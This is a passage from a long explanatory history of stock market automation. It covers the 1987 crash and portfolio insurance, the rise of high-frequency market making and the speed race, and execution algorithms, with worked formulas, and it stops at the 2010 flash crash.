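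After 2:00 pm index arbitrage broke down. Arbitrageurs have to make both halves of a trade at nearly the same time, and DOT was so slow that they could not tell when their stocks would sell or at what price. As they withdrew, the selling pressure on stocks eased briefly. But the futures market had lost some of its most important buyers, and the futures price fell to 20 points below the index. Many stock investors took that gap as a sign that stocks would fall further and stopped buying. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter of trading.

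By the close, investors had traded 604 million shares worth just under $21 billion. Three portfolio insurers had sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three had sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Since the previous Tuesday, US stocks had lost about $1 trillion.

### DOT's overload and the broken link

Brokers sent orders for 396 million shares through DOT that day, and 112 million of those shares never traded. Most of these were in limit orders, some of which would have gone unfilled even if the system had worked perfectly. The market orders that went through were for 148 million shares to sell and 33 million to buy.

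The slowest part of DOT was the printers at the specialists' posts, which could print only 10 to 12 messages a minute, while the exchange's central switch could handle 95 a second. At a busy post, an order waited to be printed and then waited for a person to handle it. Some reports came back more than an hour late, and a customer who wanted to change the limit on an order often did not know whether the original order had already traded.

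On Tuesday the NYSE barred brokerage firms from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own accounts. This left more room for customers' orders, but it did not protect stocks from the futures market. Futures fell 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, to a level that implied a Dow of about 1,400. The Dow itself fell to just above 1,700, because investors could still see the futures price on their screens and worried about it. The Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes when the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, then lost almost 100 in half an hour after futures reopened.

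The financial system came closer to failing on Tuesday than on Monday. Futures traders settle their losses daily, so after Monday's fall they needed enormous amounts of cash, and banks hesitated to lend to firms that might already be insolvent. Two large firms waited until after 3:00 pm for $1.5 billion that the futures clearinghouse owed them. No clearinghouse defaulted, and the Brady report gives much of the credit to the Federal Reserve, which had promised that morning to supply the system with cash. Stocks recovered in the afternoon after a series of large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

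### What machines did and what people did

Portfolio insurance automated a calculation used to decide how much stock a fund should own, a bigger decision than routing, quoting or execution, but it did not automate the whole process. Some insurers ran their models throughout the day. Others ran them only after the close to save on trading costs, so their Monday sales were based on Friday's prices.

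DOT carried the stock orders to the trading floor, where a specialist still set the price of each stock. In Chicago, brokers and traders bought and sold futures face to face in a pit. Pension fund managers had chosen the strategy and the minimum portfolio value it was meant to protect.

People also decided whether to release the orders. One example is LOR, the Los Angeles firm that devised portfolio insurance. At about 2:00 pm New York time, its trader told Hayne Leland, a Berkeley finance professor and one of the firm's three partners, that he was falling behind. He needed to sell far more futures but thought the market would go to zero if he did. According to Financial History, Leland answered, "No! Don't do that!" The General Motors baskets stopped at about the same time, although by one account Wells Fargo still had 27 million shares to sell for the fund.

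The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, surveyed and interviewed the firms involved. Its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) found that many that had been following portfolio insurance earlier in October abandoned it or sold less than their plans required. The Brady report estimates that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode. Its tables show that insurers sold about $14 billion of stock and futures between October 14 and 20, before subtracting what they bought back.

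A program that sent the orders without human approval would therefore have sold considerably more. Still, this hardly counts as a success for human oversight. Insurers had also fallen behind on their selling the previous week, and the backlog gave other traders a reason to sell before Monday. Leland's veto may well have helped the market, but it left LOR's clients without the protection they thought they had bought.

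### How the human market makers performed

On Monday many specialists tried to keep trading orderly. As a group they bought just under $486 million more stock than they sold, mostly in the first 90 minutes. The commission estimated that they had at most $3 billion of buying power when the day began, while the 15 largest sellers alone sold $4.1 billion of stock. No specialist could have stopped selling on that scale, just as none could in 1962.

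The averages hide large differences between specialists, however. The commission examined 31 stocks in detail:

| What the specialists' trading did | October 19 | October 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Generally counteracted the market's direction | 58% | 39% |
| Generally reinforced it | 26% | 39% |
| Took only small positions | 16% | 22% |

In a wider sample of 50 large stocks, 30% of specialists were net sellers on Monday and 82% on Tuesday. Some had run out of money, but the commission found that this did not explain everyone's behaviour. On Tuesday morning, about a third of the specialists opened their stocks far above Monday's close, but the prices quickly fell back. The commission called these openings apparent misjudgments, though a high opening price helps a specialist with unwanted stock to sell. The Los Angeles Times' *Stock Specialists Defend Role in Market Crash* reported that the specialists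 objected to the criticism.

Nasdaq's dealers had no duty to keep trading orderly, and some of them stopped answering the telephone. Others answered as fast as they could but had too many calls to keep up. The two looked the same from outside, so the commission could not establish how many dealers had deliberately stopped answering. Many of those who did answer would trade only 100 shares at their quoted price.

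Customers could not rely on the automatic systems either. Four of the 50 largest dealers stayed out of SOES, Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, on Monday, and 18 did so on Tuesday. SOES and the dealers' own systems also shut off automatically for any stock in which the best bid had reached or passed the best offer. This protected dealers from trading at nonsensical prices, but it shut the systems down in the 50 most important stocks for an average of 43% of Monday and 53% of Tuesday. Those orders then went to the telephones. The SEC Historical Society considers the telephone system the biggest problem because it could not keep up with the automated quotes. SOES became compulsory in 1988, so dealers could no longer leave it when customers needed them.

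Futures traders who dealt for their own accounts did somewhat better at first. They bought $221 million more than they sold on Monday, mostly while prices were falling. The commission found that they stopped trading against the direction of prices after about 2:30 pm. The CFTC staff judged them more favorably, writing that exchange members absorbed customers' orders even when prices fell most.

### The dispute over the cause

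Within a few months of the crash, official studies had reached very different conclusions about it (Grundfest, 1988). Few people doubted that investors had some reason to sell, since interest rates had risen sharply and stocks were expensive by historical standards. The disagreement was about how much portfolio insurance added to the fall.

The Brady report argues that portfolio insurance added a great deal to the crash, because a handful of institutions had to sell without regard to price. Each had counted on a liquid futures market, but that liquidity was not there when they all tried to sell at once. According to *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, just 16 firms accounted for almost all the index arbitrage and customers' portfolio hedging in mid-October. In *The Crash of 1987*, Bookstaber (2017), who was at the centre of events, also blames portfolio insurance.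 He adds that the futures market in Chicago moved faster than the stock market in New York could follow.

The SEC staff's report, *The October 1987 Market Break* (1988), found no single cause. As Ruder summarised it, changed views of the economy set off the decline, and institutions selling stocks drove the fall at Monday's opening. Panic and a lack of buyers were mainly responsible for the fall in the last hour. All program trading, meaning sales of whole baskets of stock, made up 14.7% of Monday's NYSE volume. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, likewise blamed a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors in its *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988).

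The Brady report and the SEC disagree less than they seem to. Ruder also told Congress that rapid, large sales by institutions had significantly accelerated and worsened the decline, and the Brady report does not claim that portfolio insurance started it.

The CFTC staff disagreed more fundamentally, rejecting the loop between insurers and arbitrageurs, which they called the "cascade theory", as an explanation of the crash. Index arbitrage accounted for only 38 million of the shares sold on October 19, about 6% of volume. Insurers sold futures all day, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls. And when the selling stopped, prices did not bounce back. On October 26 the Dow fell 157 points with no reported index arbitrage, closing only 55 points above its October 19 close.

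The last argument is the strongest. If mechanical selling had pushed prices far below what investors thought stocks were worth, prices should have recovered once the selling ended. They recovered only partly. The Dow later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, still far below Friday's 2,250. This suggests that insurers' selling explains some of Monday's final plunge better than it explains the new price level. The comparison of selling and prices during the day is less persuasive, since it cannot account for traders who sold because they expected the insurers to sell, or buyers who stayed away for the same reason.

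Richard Roll's *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) compared 23 national stock markets. All of them fell that month, and the US decline was the fifth smallest in local currency. Countries with computer-directed trading did no worse than the others and, if anything, slightly better. So a market could crash without portfolio insurance. But portfolio insurance could still have made the American crash worse, and American selling could have spread abroad. London fell almost 22% over October 19 and 20 and Tokyo 16.9%, and the SEC's staff concluded that foreign markets mostly followed the US. Roll's monthly data also cannot show much about what happened in a single afternoon.

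For *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Robert Shiller (1987) mailed questionnaires to individual and institutional investors during the week of the crash. He found no news story from that Monday or the weekend before it that explained what they did. Most thought the cause was other investors' psychology. Users of portfolio insurance were only a small share of the investors who had planned to sell after prices fell by a certain amount. These answers suggest that people could produce the same feedback without computers. But the survey counted investors rather than the amounts they sold, and a single pension fund sold more than $1 billion of stock on October 19.

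Defenders of portfolio insurance point to its small size. Insurers sold less than $6 billion of stock and futures on October 19, about 0.2% of a $3 trillion stock market, and it seems odd that sales that small could contribute much to a fall of more than 20%. Executives at Wells Fargo argued for decades that portfolio insurance was a scapegoat, according to Financial History. Fund managers also told the CFTC that without futures they would have sold stocks instead.

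Leland himself offered one answer. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gerard Gennotte and Leland (1990) model a market in which most investors know little about what stocks are worth and learn from watching prices. When an insurer sells, these investors cannot tell whether the seller is following a formula or has bad news, so they lower their own estimates. The lower price therefore attracts few buyers, and the insurers have to sell more. With enough of this hidden selling, the price can drop suddenly to a much lower level, even though everyone is behaving rationally and no important news has arrived. The same selling would have a much smaller effect if the insurers announced it in advance.

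The model shows that portfolio insurance could still be to blame for the crash despite the small size of its sales, a notable concession from one of the strategy's inventors. But the model fits October 19 imperfectly because the selling was not really hidden. Traders had spent the weekend expecting it, although they didn't know how much the insurers would sell or when they would stop.

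## How market making passed to machines and became a race for speed

On October 19, 1987, people set the quoted prices on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. By 2009, high-frequency trading accounted for about half of all US stock trades, according to the SEC Historical Society, and programs did most of the quoting.

### A price, a width and a size

A market maker chooses a price to quote around, a gap between his bid and offer, and a number of shares for each. Any trade, cancelled order or move in a related stock can make these choices wrong, so he revises them constantly.

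Suppose a stock is worth $20.00, and a market maker bids $19.99 and offers at $20.01. If one customer sells him 100 shares and the next one buys them, he earns $2. But buyers and sellers rarely alternate. If five customers in a row each sell him 100 shares, he owns 500 shares he didn't want, and a 10-cent fall in the price costs him $50. To earn that back, he needs 25 pairs of customers in which one sells him 100 shares and the other buys them.

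He may also be trading with someone who knows more than he does, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose one customer in ten knows that the price is about to move by 10 cents. The market maker gains a cent a share from each of the other nine and loses nine cents a share to the tenth, so he breaks even. If two customers in ten know, he has to quote two cents either side of $20.00 to break even, and the other eight pay twice as much to trade.

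The General Accounting Office (GAO) explained in *The Effects of SOES on the Nasdaq Market* (1998) that dealers liked to negotiate partly because a conversation helped them judge how much a customer knew. A firm that fills orders automatically has no such conversation. It can protect itself from better-informed customers by widening its spread or offering fewer shares, but it loses business either way. If it is fast enough, it can protect itself without losing customers by changing its quotes before other traders can react.

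### The reservation price

In 2008 Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published a formula for the first of these risks, holding unwanted stock. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) describes their work as the foundation of contemporary market-making models. It gives the price around which a market maker should centre his quotes:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here r is the reservation price and s is the mid-price, halfway between the market's best bid and best offer. He holds q shares, where q is negative if he has sold borrowed shares. γ measures how much he dislikes risk, σ is the volatility of the price in dollars, and T − t is the time left in the session.

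The formula follows from two assumptions set out in *Looking into informal currency markets as Limit Order Books* (2025), that the price moves at random and that the market maker's dislike of risk does not depend on how much cash he has. Under these assumptions, q shares held to the end of the session are worth their market value minus a penalty of ½γq²σ²(T − t). Because the penalty grows with the square of q, each additional share adds more to it than the one before. Buying one more share adds (q + ½)γσ²(T − t) to the penalty, so he should pay at most s minus that amount. Selling one removes (q − ½)γσ²(T − t), so he should accept any price above s minus that amount. The reservation price is halfway between these two limits.

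In an invented example, the mid-price is $20.00, volatility is $0.40 a day, half a day is left and γ is 0.00025. If the market maker owns 500 shares, his reservation price is below the mid-price by 500 × 0.00025 × 0.40² × 0.5, or one cent, which makes it $19.99.

Avellaneda and Stoikov have a separate formula for the width:

spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) × ln(1 + γ/k)

The new symbol, k, measures how quickly customers disappear as a quote moves away from the mid-price. If k is 100, each additional cent of distance reduces the flow of orders by about 63%, and the formula gives a spread of two cents. The quotes are then:

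| Position | Reservation price | Bid | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | $20.00 | $19.99 | $20.01 |
| Owns 500 | $19.99 | $19.98 | $20.00 |
| Owes 500 | $20.01 | $20.00 | $20.02 |
| Owns 500, volatility doubles | $19.96 | $19.95 | $19.97 |

Suppose other traders are bidding $19.99 and offering $20.01. A market maker who owns 500 shares has the lowest offer, so the next buyer will probably buy some of those shares. The last row is more worrying because the offer of $19.97 is below other traders' bids and would trade at once in a real order book. The formula squares volatility, so doubling volatility makes the adjustment four times as large. A market maker who waited for buyers in a calm market now competes with everyone else who wants to sell.

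The model ignores the minimum price step, the queue of orders at each price, order sizes and fees, as *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* points out. It also leaves out adverse selection, because its price moves independently of who trades. *Dealing with the Inventory Risk* (2011) lists several successors, including a model by Cartea, Jaimungal and Ricci that adds better-informed customers.

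Researchers still build on the 2008 formula. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers programs that learn to quote prices by trial and error, counts the formula among the most important contributions to the field. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) combines it with a later model, using only simulated prices. Trading firms keep their own models secret, so outsiders don't know how closely those models follow the published ones.

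A person with a calculator could work out any row of the table in a minute, but a program can do so after every event in thousands of stocks.

### Slow quotes on Nasdaq

The SOES bandits had already taught Nasdaq dealers how much a slow quote could cost. In an example from the GAO, news arrives and most dealers in a stock raise their quotes to $20.25 bid and $20.50 offered, but one dealer is busy with another stock and still shows $19.75 and $20.00. A day trader could buy 1,000 shares, the usual maximum, from that dealer through SOES at $20.00 and sell them elsewhere at $20.25, making $250.

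Firms that specialised in this business gave their customers software that flagged such quotes. By September 1995 day traders accounted for about 83% of the shares traded on SOES, which Nasdaq had built for small investors. Dealers told the GAO that at first they could not watch all their stocks closely enough. Some stopped making markets in certain stocks, while others automated the monitoring of their quotes, and easy opportunities for the day traders became rarer.

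Dealers also said that these losses forced them to widen their spreads, while the day-trading firms replied that their trading made dealers keep prices up to date. The GAO reviewed six studies and concluded that none had separated the effect of SOES from other changes at the time. The dealers' complaint is less persuasive because competition among them was not working well. In 1996 the SEC reported that they widely followed an anticompetitive convention about the price steps in which they quoted.

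### Electronic networks and prices in cents

The SEC responded with order-handling rules in 1997 that let other people's quotes compete with the dealers' and brought electronic communication networks, or ECNs, into the public market. An ECN is a computer system that matches customers' limit orders with one another, as Instinet had done for institutions. More than ten new networks appeared within a few years, according to Markets Media, a trade publication.

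A trader could now act as a market maker on an ECN without a post on the floor or a dealer's obligations. From 1997, one network, Island, paid a rebate to traders whose waiting orders were filled and charged the traders who filled them. The practice had spread across the industry by the mid-2000s.

Smaller price steps then made the old way of quoting much less profitable. Exchanges had already gone from pricing shares in eighths of a dollar to sixteenths, and by April 2001 all of them priced shares in cents. The minimum spread fell from 12.5 cents to one cent. A dealer who bought and sold 10,000 shares a day at the minimum spread had earned $1,250 and now earned $100. Dealers needed far more trades to make a living, which was easier for a program than for a person.

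Several new firms built their business on such programs. Former floor traders Stephen Schuler and Daniel Tierney founded Getco in Chicago in 1999. Dave Cummings started Tradebot in Kansas City the same year. An older firm, Automated Trading Desk, accounted for about 6% of volume on both Nasdaq and the NYSE, and Citigroup bought it in 2007.

Traflet and Gruver (2015) argue in *The Quixotic Quest for Fairness* that technology alone would not have produced high-frequency trading. They trace it to decades of rule changes, including the switch to prices in cents and the SEC's efforts to weaken the NYSE's dominance. Their chronology supports them on one important point, because computers could match orders in the late 1970s, but fast market making became a large business only after rule changes created places where programs could quote and made the old spreads impossible to maintain.

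### The end of the specialist

The NYSE automated its quotes to relieve its clerks. In 2002, clerks at the specialists' posts still published most changes in the best bid and offer by hand. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) reports that they typed from the opening to the close and could barely keep up. If a specialist ignored a new order that changed the best price, software published the order after 30 seconds.

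On January 29, 2003, the exchange began to introduce autoquote, which published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Its managers wanted to free specialists and clerks to manage a new kind of quote for orders of 15,000 shares or more. Hardly anyone used the large quotes, and the exchange dropped them in 2005 but kept autoquote.

People still carried out most trades on the NYSE in 2005, when automatic fills made up only about 11% of volume, according to the SEC's order approving the Hybrid Market (*Order Approving Proposed Rule Change*, Federal Register, 2006). The automatic system took orders of up to 1,099 shares, and a customer had to wait 30 seconds before sending another. The Hybrid Market removed most of these restrictions, and by 2008 the size limit was one million shares.

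Specialists could now use their own algorithms to quote and trade. They had to keep a record of every message these algorithms sent and hire an independent auditor to review them each year. The exchange also set price limits, called liquidity replenishment points, at which automatic trading in a stock stopped for several seconds. The pause gave specialists and brokers a chance to step in during a large move.

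These changes did not save the specialist's position. The NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% in 2005 to about a quarter in 2008. That year the exchange proposed replacing specialists with designated market makers. Under the plan in the SEC's *Notice of Filing* (2008), the new market makers would lose the specialist's advance look at incoming orders and would no longer act as broker for the orders in the book. In return, they would have more freedom to manage their own risk, though they would also have a duty to quote at the best national prices. Getco became a designated market maker in 2010.

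Catherine Kinney, the NYSE's president in the mid-2000s, told the SEC Historical Society that exchange officials already knew the specialist system could never carry the volume they needed to compete. Her account supports the usual explanation that volume outgrew the specialists, but it also points to pressure from competitors. The average NYSE trade sped up from two minutes in 1984 to 14 seconds in 2005, but the exchange's electronic rivals took a second or less.

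In 2017 the NYSE was still making its old argument to customers that "nothing can take the place of human judgment and accountability". It said its designated market makers worked both manually and electronically.

### What investors gained

The exchange introduced autoquote in stages, so Hendershott and colleagues could test the effects of faster quoting by comparing stocks that had autoquote with stocks that did not yet have it, in a sample of 1,082. The exchange started with six large stocks, added more than 200 over the next two months and extended it to the rest on May 27, 2003. The researchers could not see which orders came from programs, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume as a measure of algorithmic trading.

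They split what customers paid into the part the market maker keeps and the part he loses when the price moves against him. Suppose a customer buys at $20.01 when the mid-price is $20.00, and five minutes later the mid-price is $20.004. Of the one cent the customer paid above the mid-price, the market maker keeps 0.6 cents and loses 0.4 cents to the price rise.

In large stocks, more algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, entirely because traders posting quotes lost less to better-informed traders. By one measure, a typical increase in algorithmic trading reduced these losses by about 1.2 basis points (hundredths of a percent), from an average of about two. The researchers suspect that programs cancelled old quotes before better-informed traders could trade against them.

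Market makers' revenue per trade rose, although the researchers had expected competition among programs to reduce it. They suggest it rose because few firms had good algorithms at first. Specialists took part in a smaller share of trading in the largest stocks, so most of the additional revenue probably went to other firms. The study found no significant effect in smaller stocks, but most of those stocks switched on the same day, which left little to compare.

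The staggered introduction makes this unusually strong evidence that faster quoting helped investors in large stocks. It is much weaker evidence on whether investors benefit when a firm's reaction time falls from a thousandth of a second to a millionth. Most of the long-run decline in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed at those speeds.

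### A race measured in microseconds

Futures on the S&P 500 trade electronically in Chicago as the E-Mini. Shares in SPY, a fund that holds the same 500 stocks, trade in and around New York. The two prices should move together, and they do over a minute but not over a millisecond, because news of a trade in one market takes time to reach the other. If the futures price jumps, every offer to sell the fund at the old price is a bargain until the seller cancels it or someone buys.

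Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used the exchanges' own data feeds, which record events to the millisecond, to measure how long such bargains last. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to notice a signal and press a button:

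| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Average NYSE trade, 2005 | 14 seconds |
| Human reaction | About 250 milliseconds |
| Median futures opportunity, 2005 | 97 milliseconds |
| Median futures opportunity, 2011 | 7 milliseconds |
| Usual winning margin in London, 2015 | 5–10 microseconds |

By 2005, these trading opportunities were already disappearing before a person could see them on a screen. Faster machines changed who collected the profits but left the total about the same, at around $75 million a year for this one pair of securities.

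Exchanges process messages one at a time, so someone is always first. Suppose ten firms are equally fast, and one of them is displaying a quote when a move in the futures price makes it outdated. That firm sends a cancellation, and the other nine send orders to trade against the quote. The cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. If the quoting firm is slower than the rest, it loses every time. It must then charge a wider spread to cover the loss, become faster or stop quoting.

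This differs from ordinary adverse selection because nobody has private information; all ten firms see the same futures price. Firms have spent heavily on microwave links, specialised chips and space on the roofs of exchanges to see that price slightly earlier. When the NYSE opened its data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey, in 2010, brokers could pay to keep their computers a few feet from the machines that match orders.

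Ordinary market data show only who won such races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also covers the losers. It uses London Stock Exchange records of every message about the 350 largest British stocks over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including orders and cancellations that arrived too late.

Researchers found an average of 537 races per stock per day in the 100 largest stocks, about one a minute. The winner usually beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A human reaction takes at least 25,000 times as long. The faster machine did not always win, because about 4% of the time the exchange's own systems processed the later message first.

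An average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of them. With 537 races a day in each of 100 stocks, the total came to about £27 million a year on one exchange. Races made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of them, mostly by trading against other people's quotes. Everyone else posted the quotes for 58% of the shares traded in races but traded against quotes for only 20%.

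The researchers estimate that the races cost other investors about half a basis point, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Removing that cost would make it 17% cheaper to trade immediately. Extended to stock markets worldwide, the estimate comes to roughly $5 billion a year, but this is a large extrapolation from nine weeks of London data. Those data are also 11 years old, and firms have since become faster.

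The average investor in the London sample paid a little over three basis points to trade, whereas a spread of an eighth of a dollar on a $20 stock was more than 60. The race for speed is wasteful and costs investors money, but that cost is only a small part of what they gained when machines and smaller price steps replaced the old spreads. These figures don't fit well with either the writer Michael Lewis's claim that the market is rigged or the claim by a lobbyist for high-frequency firms that widespread latency arbitrage is a myth.

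### Who stays when prices fall

Low spreads are less useful if market makers withdraw on bad days. Human dealers did this too, and many Nasdaq dealers withdrew from the Small Order Execution System (SOES) in October 1987. After SOES became compulsory in 1988, a dealer who left a stock without an acceptable excuse could not return for 20 business days. Far fewer dealers withdrew when the market fell sharply in October 1989, and the SEC gave the new rules much of the credit. On October 27, 1997, when the Dow fell 7.2%, SOES took in about 114,000 orders, up from a daily average of 83,000 the week before, and small investors kept their access to dealers.

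Most high-frequency firms have no comparable duty. Traflet and Gruver object that the specialist's early view of orders has in effect passed to firms with no public responsibility. Another concern is that, under the reservation-price formula, a cautious market maker with unwanted stock should lower his quotes or start selling when volatility jumps, however fast his computer is.

The best evidence on whether high-frequency traders steady prices during sharp moves is mixed. In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied sudden, very large price moves in Nasdaq stocks. When one stock moved sharply, high-frequency traders on balance traded against the move and so softened it. When several stocks moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. A firm can absorb unwanted shares in one company and offset the risk elsewhere, but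 this is much harder when everything is falling. On May 6, 2010, some fast market makers stopped quoting altogether.

A fast firm can manage many small positions cheaply, but its capital is limited, as the specialists' was in 1987. The rules of 1988 suggest that a duty to quote can help keep market makers trading, at least while they can afford the losses.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose to end the race with frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills them together at a single price.

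Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $20.00 when a jump in futures makes them worth $20.05. Under continuous trading, the fastest buyer makes $50. In a batch auction, the market maker can cancel before the batch closes. If he doesn't, all the buyers bid in the same auction and push the price towards $20.05, so he loses little. Being 10 microseconds faster helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the batch, which is one ten-thousandth of a 100-millisecond batch.

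Investors would wait up to a tenth of a second for a trade, a delay no person would notice. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also make the plausible prediction that batches would make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer and computers would have time to process what had happened.

Batch auctions face an obvious commercial obstacle, because exchanges sell fast data and space next to their computers, and the auctions would make both less valuable. Taiwan's stock exchange ran on batch auctions for many years, most recently every five seconds, so the design can work in a large market. The exchange switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

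Exchanges have been more willing to try speed bumps, which are short deliberate delays. IEX, which became an American stock exchange in 2016, delays messages by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through a coil of optical fibre. During the delay, it can update the prices of hidden orders that customers have tied to the market's best quotes. An ordinary displayed quote gets little protection, because the market maker's cancellation has to pass through the same coil.

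An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade immediately, but not cancellations. This protects slow market makers, though it also lets fast ones withdraw quotes that an investor has already sent an order to trade against. In 2020, the SEC rejected one such plan, a four-millisecond delay on Cboe's EDGA exchange.

In 2015 TSX Alpha, one of several Canadian exchanges, introduced a speed bump that delayed orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted some market makers' orders. In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2017) found that fast market makers on Alpha earned more and that the quality of the market as a whole suffered. In *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, Anderson, Andrews, Devani and colleagues (2018) studied the same change and found no effect on trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the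 effect of the delay harder to isolate. Neither study suggests that the speed bump made trading cheaper for investors overall.

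## How execution algorithms carry out large orders

If a pension fund sells a million shares quickly, it pushes down the price it receives, but if it sells slowly, the price may fall for an unrelated reason before it finishes.

An execution algorithm follows rules to weigh these dangers, which a floor broker weighed by judgment, and it usually leaves the choice of venue to an order router.

### The cost of speed and the risk of delay

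Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, gave this trade-off the mathematical form that researchers still start from. They measure the result by implementation shortfall, which is what the shares were worth at the starting price minus what the seller actually receives. Nobody knows the shortfall in advance, so each schedule has an expected shortfall, E, and a variance, V, which measures how far the result may stray from E. The best schedule minimises

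E + λV

where λ (lambda) measures how much the seller dislikes risk. A seller with a λ of zero cares only about the average cost.

In one example, a fund sells one million shares priced at $50 over five days. The stock trades five million shares a day, and the standard deviation of its daily price change is 95 cents. For each 1% of daily volume the fund sells, the price it receives drops by 12.5 cents. Selling everything on the first day would therefore cost $2.50 a share, or $2.5 million, before smaller charges. But holding all the shares for another day could easily lose the fund $950,000 through ordinary price movements.

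The solution gives the number of shares the fund should still hold at time t:

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ ≈ √(λσ²/η)

X is the size of the order, T the time allowed, σ the volatility of the price and η (eta) the temporary price impact of selling faster. Sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows almost exponentially, so the fund's holdings fall steeply at first and then level off. κ (kappa) determines how steeply they fall. With a λ of one millionth, κ is about 0.6 per day, and the fund sells roughly two-thirds of its shares in the first 1.7 days.

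The table applies their formulas to three schedules:

| Schedule | Shares sold on days 1 to 5 | Expected cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slices (λ = 0) | 200,000 each day | $662,500 | $1,041,000 |
| λ = one millionth | 458,000; 252,000; 142,000; 86,000; 62,000 | $911,000 | $603,000 |
| Everything at once | 1,000,000 on day 1 | $2,562,500 | None |

The last row has no risk only because the model treats the first day's sale as immediate.

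Doubling λ raises the first day's sales from 458,000 shares to about 571,000. Doubling volatility raises them to about 688,000, because the formula squares σ. Doubling η, which means the stock is less liquid, lowers them to about 360,000. The model also includes a permanent price impact, which hardly affects the timing because it costs the fund $125,000 on almost any schedule.

With λ at a tenth of its value in the table, selling slightly faster than in equal slices raises the expected cost by only about 1% and lowers the standard deviation by almost 8%. Almgren and Chriss conclude that only a seller who is completely indifferent to risk should use equal slices.

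The best schedule sells the same fraction each day whether the fund has ten thousand shares or ten million, which looks wrong. Almgren and Chriss acknowledge that this follows from their assumption that price impact rises linearly, and they suggest using a higher η for very large orders.

The fund can also work out the whole schedule before it starts, because in the model past prices contain no information about future ones. Later researchers found that reacting to prices can still help. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Execution via a Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective* (2022) describes how Lorenz and Almgren improved on the fixed schedule in 2007 by trading faster after the price had moved in the trader's favour. A fixed schedule also can't allow for surprises, so Almgren and Chriss advise traders to watch for them and change course quickly.

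### Four kinds of algorithm

Brokers sell execution algorithms under many names, but most are variations on a few designs. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, describes these designs in *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study of the currency market.

The simplest execution algorithm is the time-weighted average price algorithm, or TWAP, which spreads a sale evenly over a set period. To sell $60 million in an hour, it sells about $1 million a minute. It compares its progress with the schedule as often as once a second. If it is ahead, it can wait. If it is on schedule, it offers a small amount at the best offer price and waits for a buyer. If it falls far behind, it sells to the highest bidder. Most versions vary the timing at random, because traders who recognise a regular pattern can sell ahead of it, as some did to the portfolio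 insurers in 1987.

A volume-weighted average price algorithm, or VWAP, sells more at times of day when the market is usually busy. If 20% of a stock's volume normally trades in the last half hour, the algorithm leaves 20% of the order for then. The aim is to match the average price of all trades that day, weighted by trade size. This is difficult because, as Jaimungal and Cartea (2016) point out in *Targeting Execution*, nobody knows the day's volume until it is over. A fund can also match the average and still lose a lot of money, because if the price falls 10% during the day, the average falls too.

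A percentage-of-volume (POV) algorithm sells a fixed share of the market's current trading volume. According to the manual for a version sold by CQG, a trading software company, the program checks at each interval how much traded in the previous one and sends an order for a set percentage of that amount. The interval is one second by default. If 100 contracts traded and the setting is 5%, the program sends an order for at most five.

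Implementation shortfall algorithms try to minimise the gap between the starting price and the price at which the order is carried out, much as Almgren and Chriss proposed. They generally sell fastest at the beginning and recalculate as conditions change.

| Algorithm | What it watches | What it ignores in its basic form |
|---|---|---|
| TWAP | The clock and its own progress | How much others are trading; how far the price has moved |
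| VWAP | Usual volume at each time of day | Unusual volume today; how far the price has moved |
| POV | Volume in the last interval | How far the price has moved; the deadline; why volume is high |
| Implementation shortfall | The starting price, volatility and estimated impact | The day's average price; often the deadline |

BIS adds certainty of finishing to the aims of low impact and low risk, and argues that no algorithm can be best at all three. A TWAP order will finish on time but may trade at bad prices, while a POV order may not finish on a quiet day.

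TWAP was the most widely used execution algorithm in the currency market in 2020. American stock investors preferred more elaborate designs. Their three most popular strategies that year were implementation shortfall, VWAP and algorithms that trade only in private venues, according to the research firm Greenwich (2021). Implementation shortfall accounted for 20% of the volume traded through algorithms.

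### When a fixed share of volume feeds itself

If a fund uses a POV algorithm set to 9% to sell 75,000 stock index futures, and the market trades 20,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm will sell 1,800 a minute. The full order would take about 42 minutes. A mutual fund group used a 9% setting on May 6, 2010, with no limit on price or time, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

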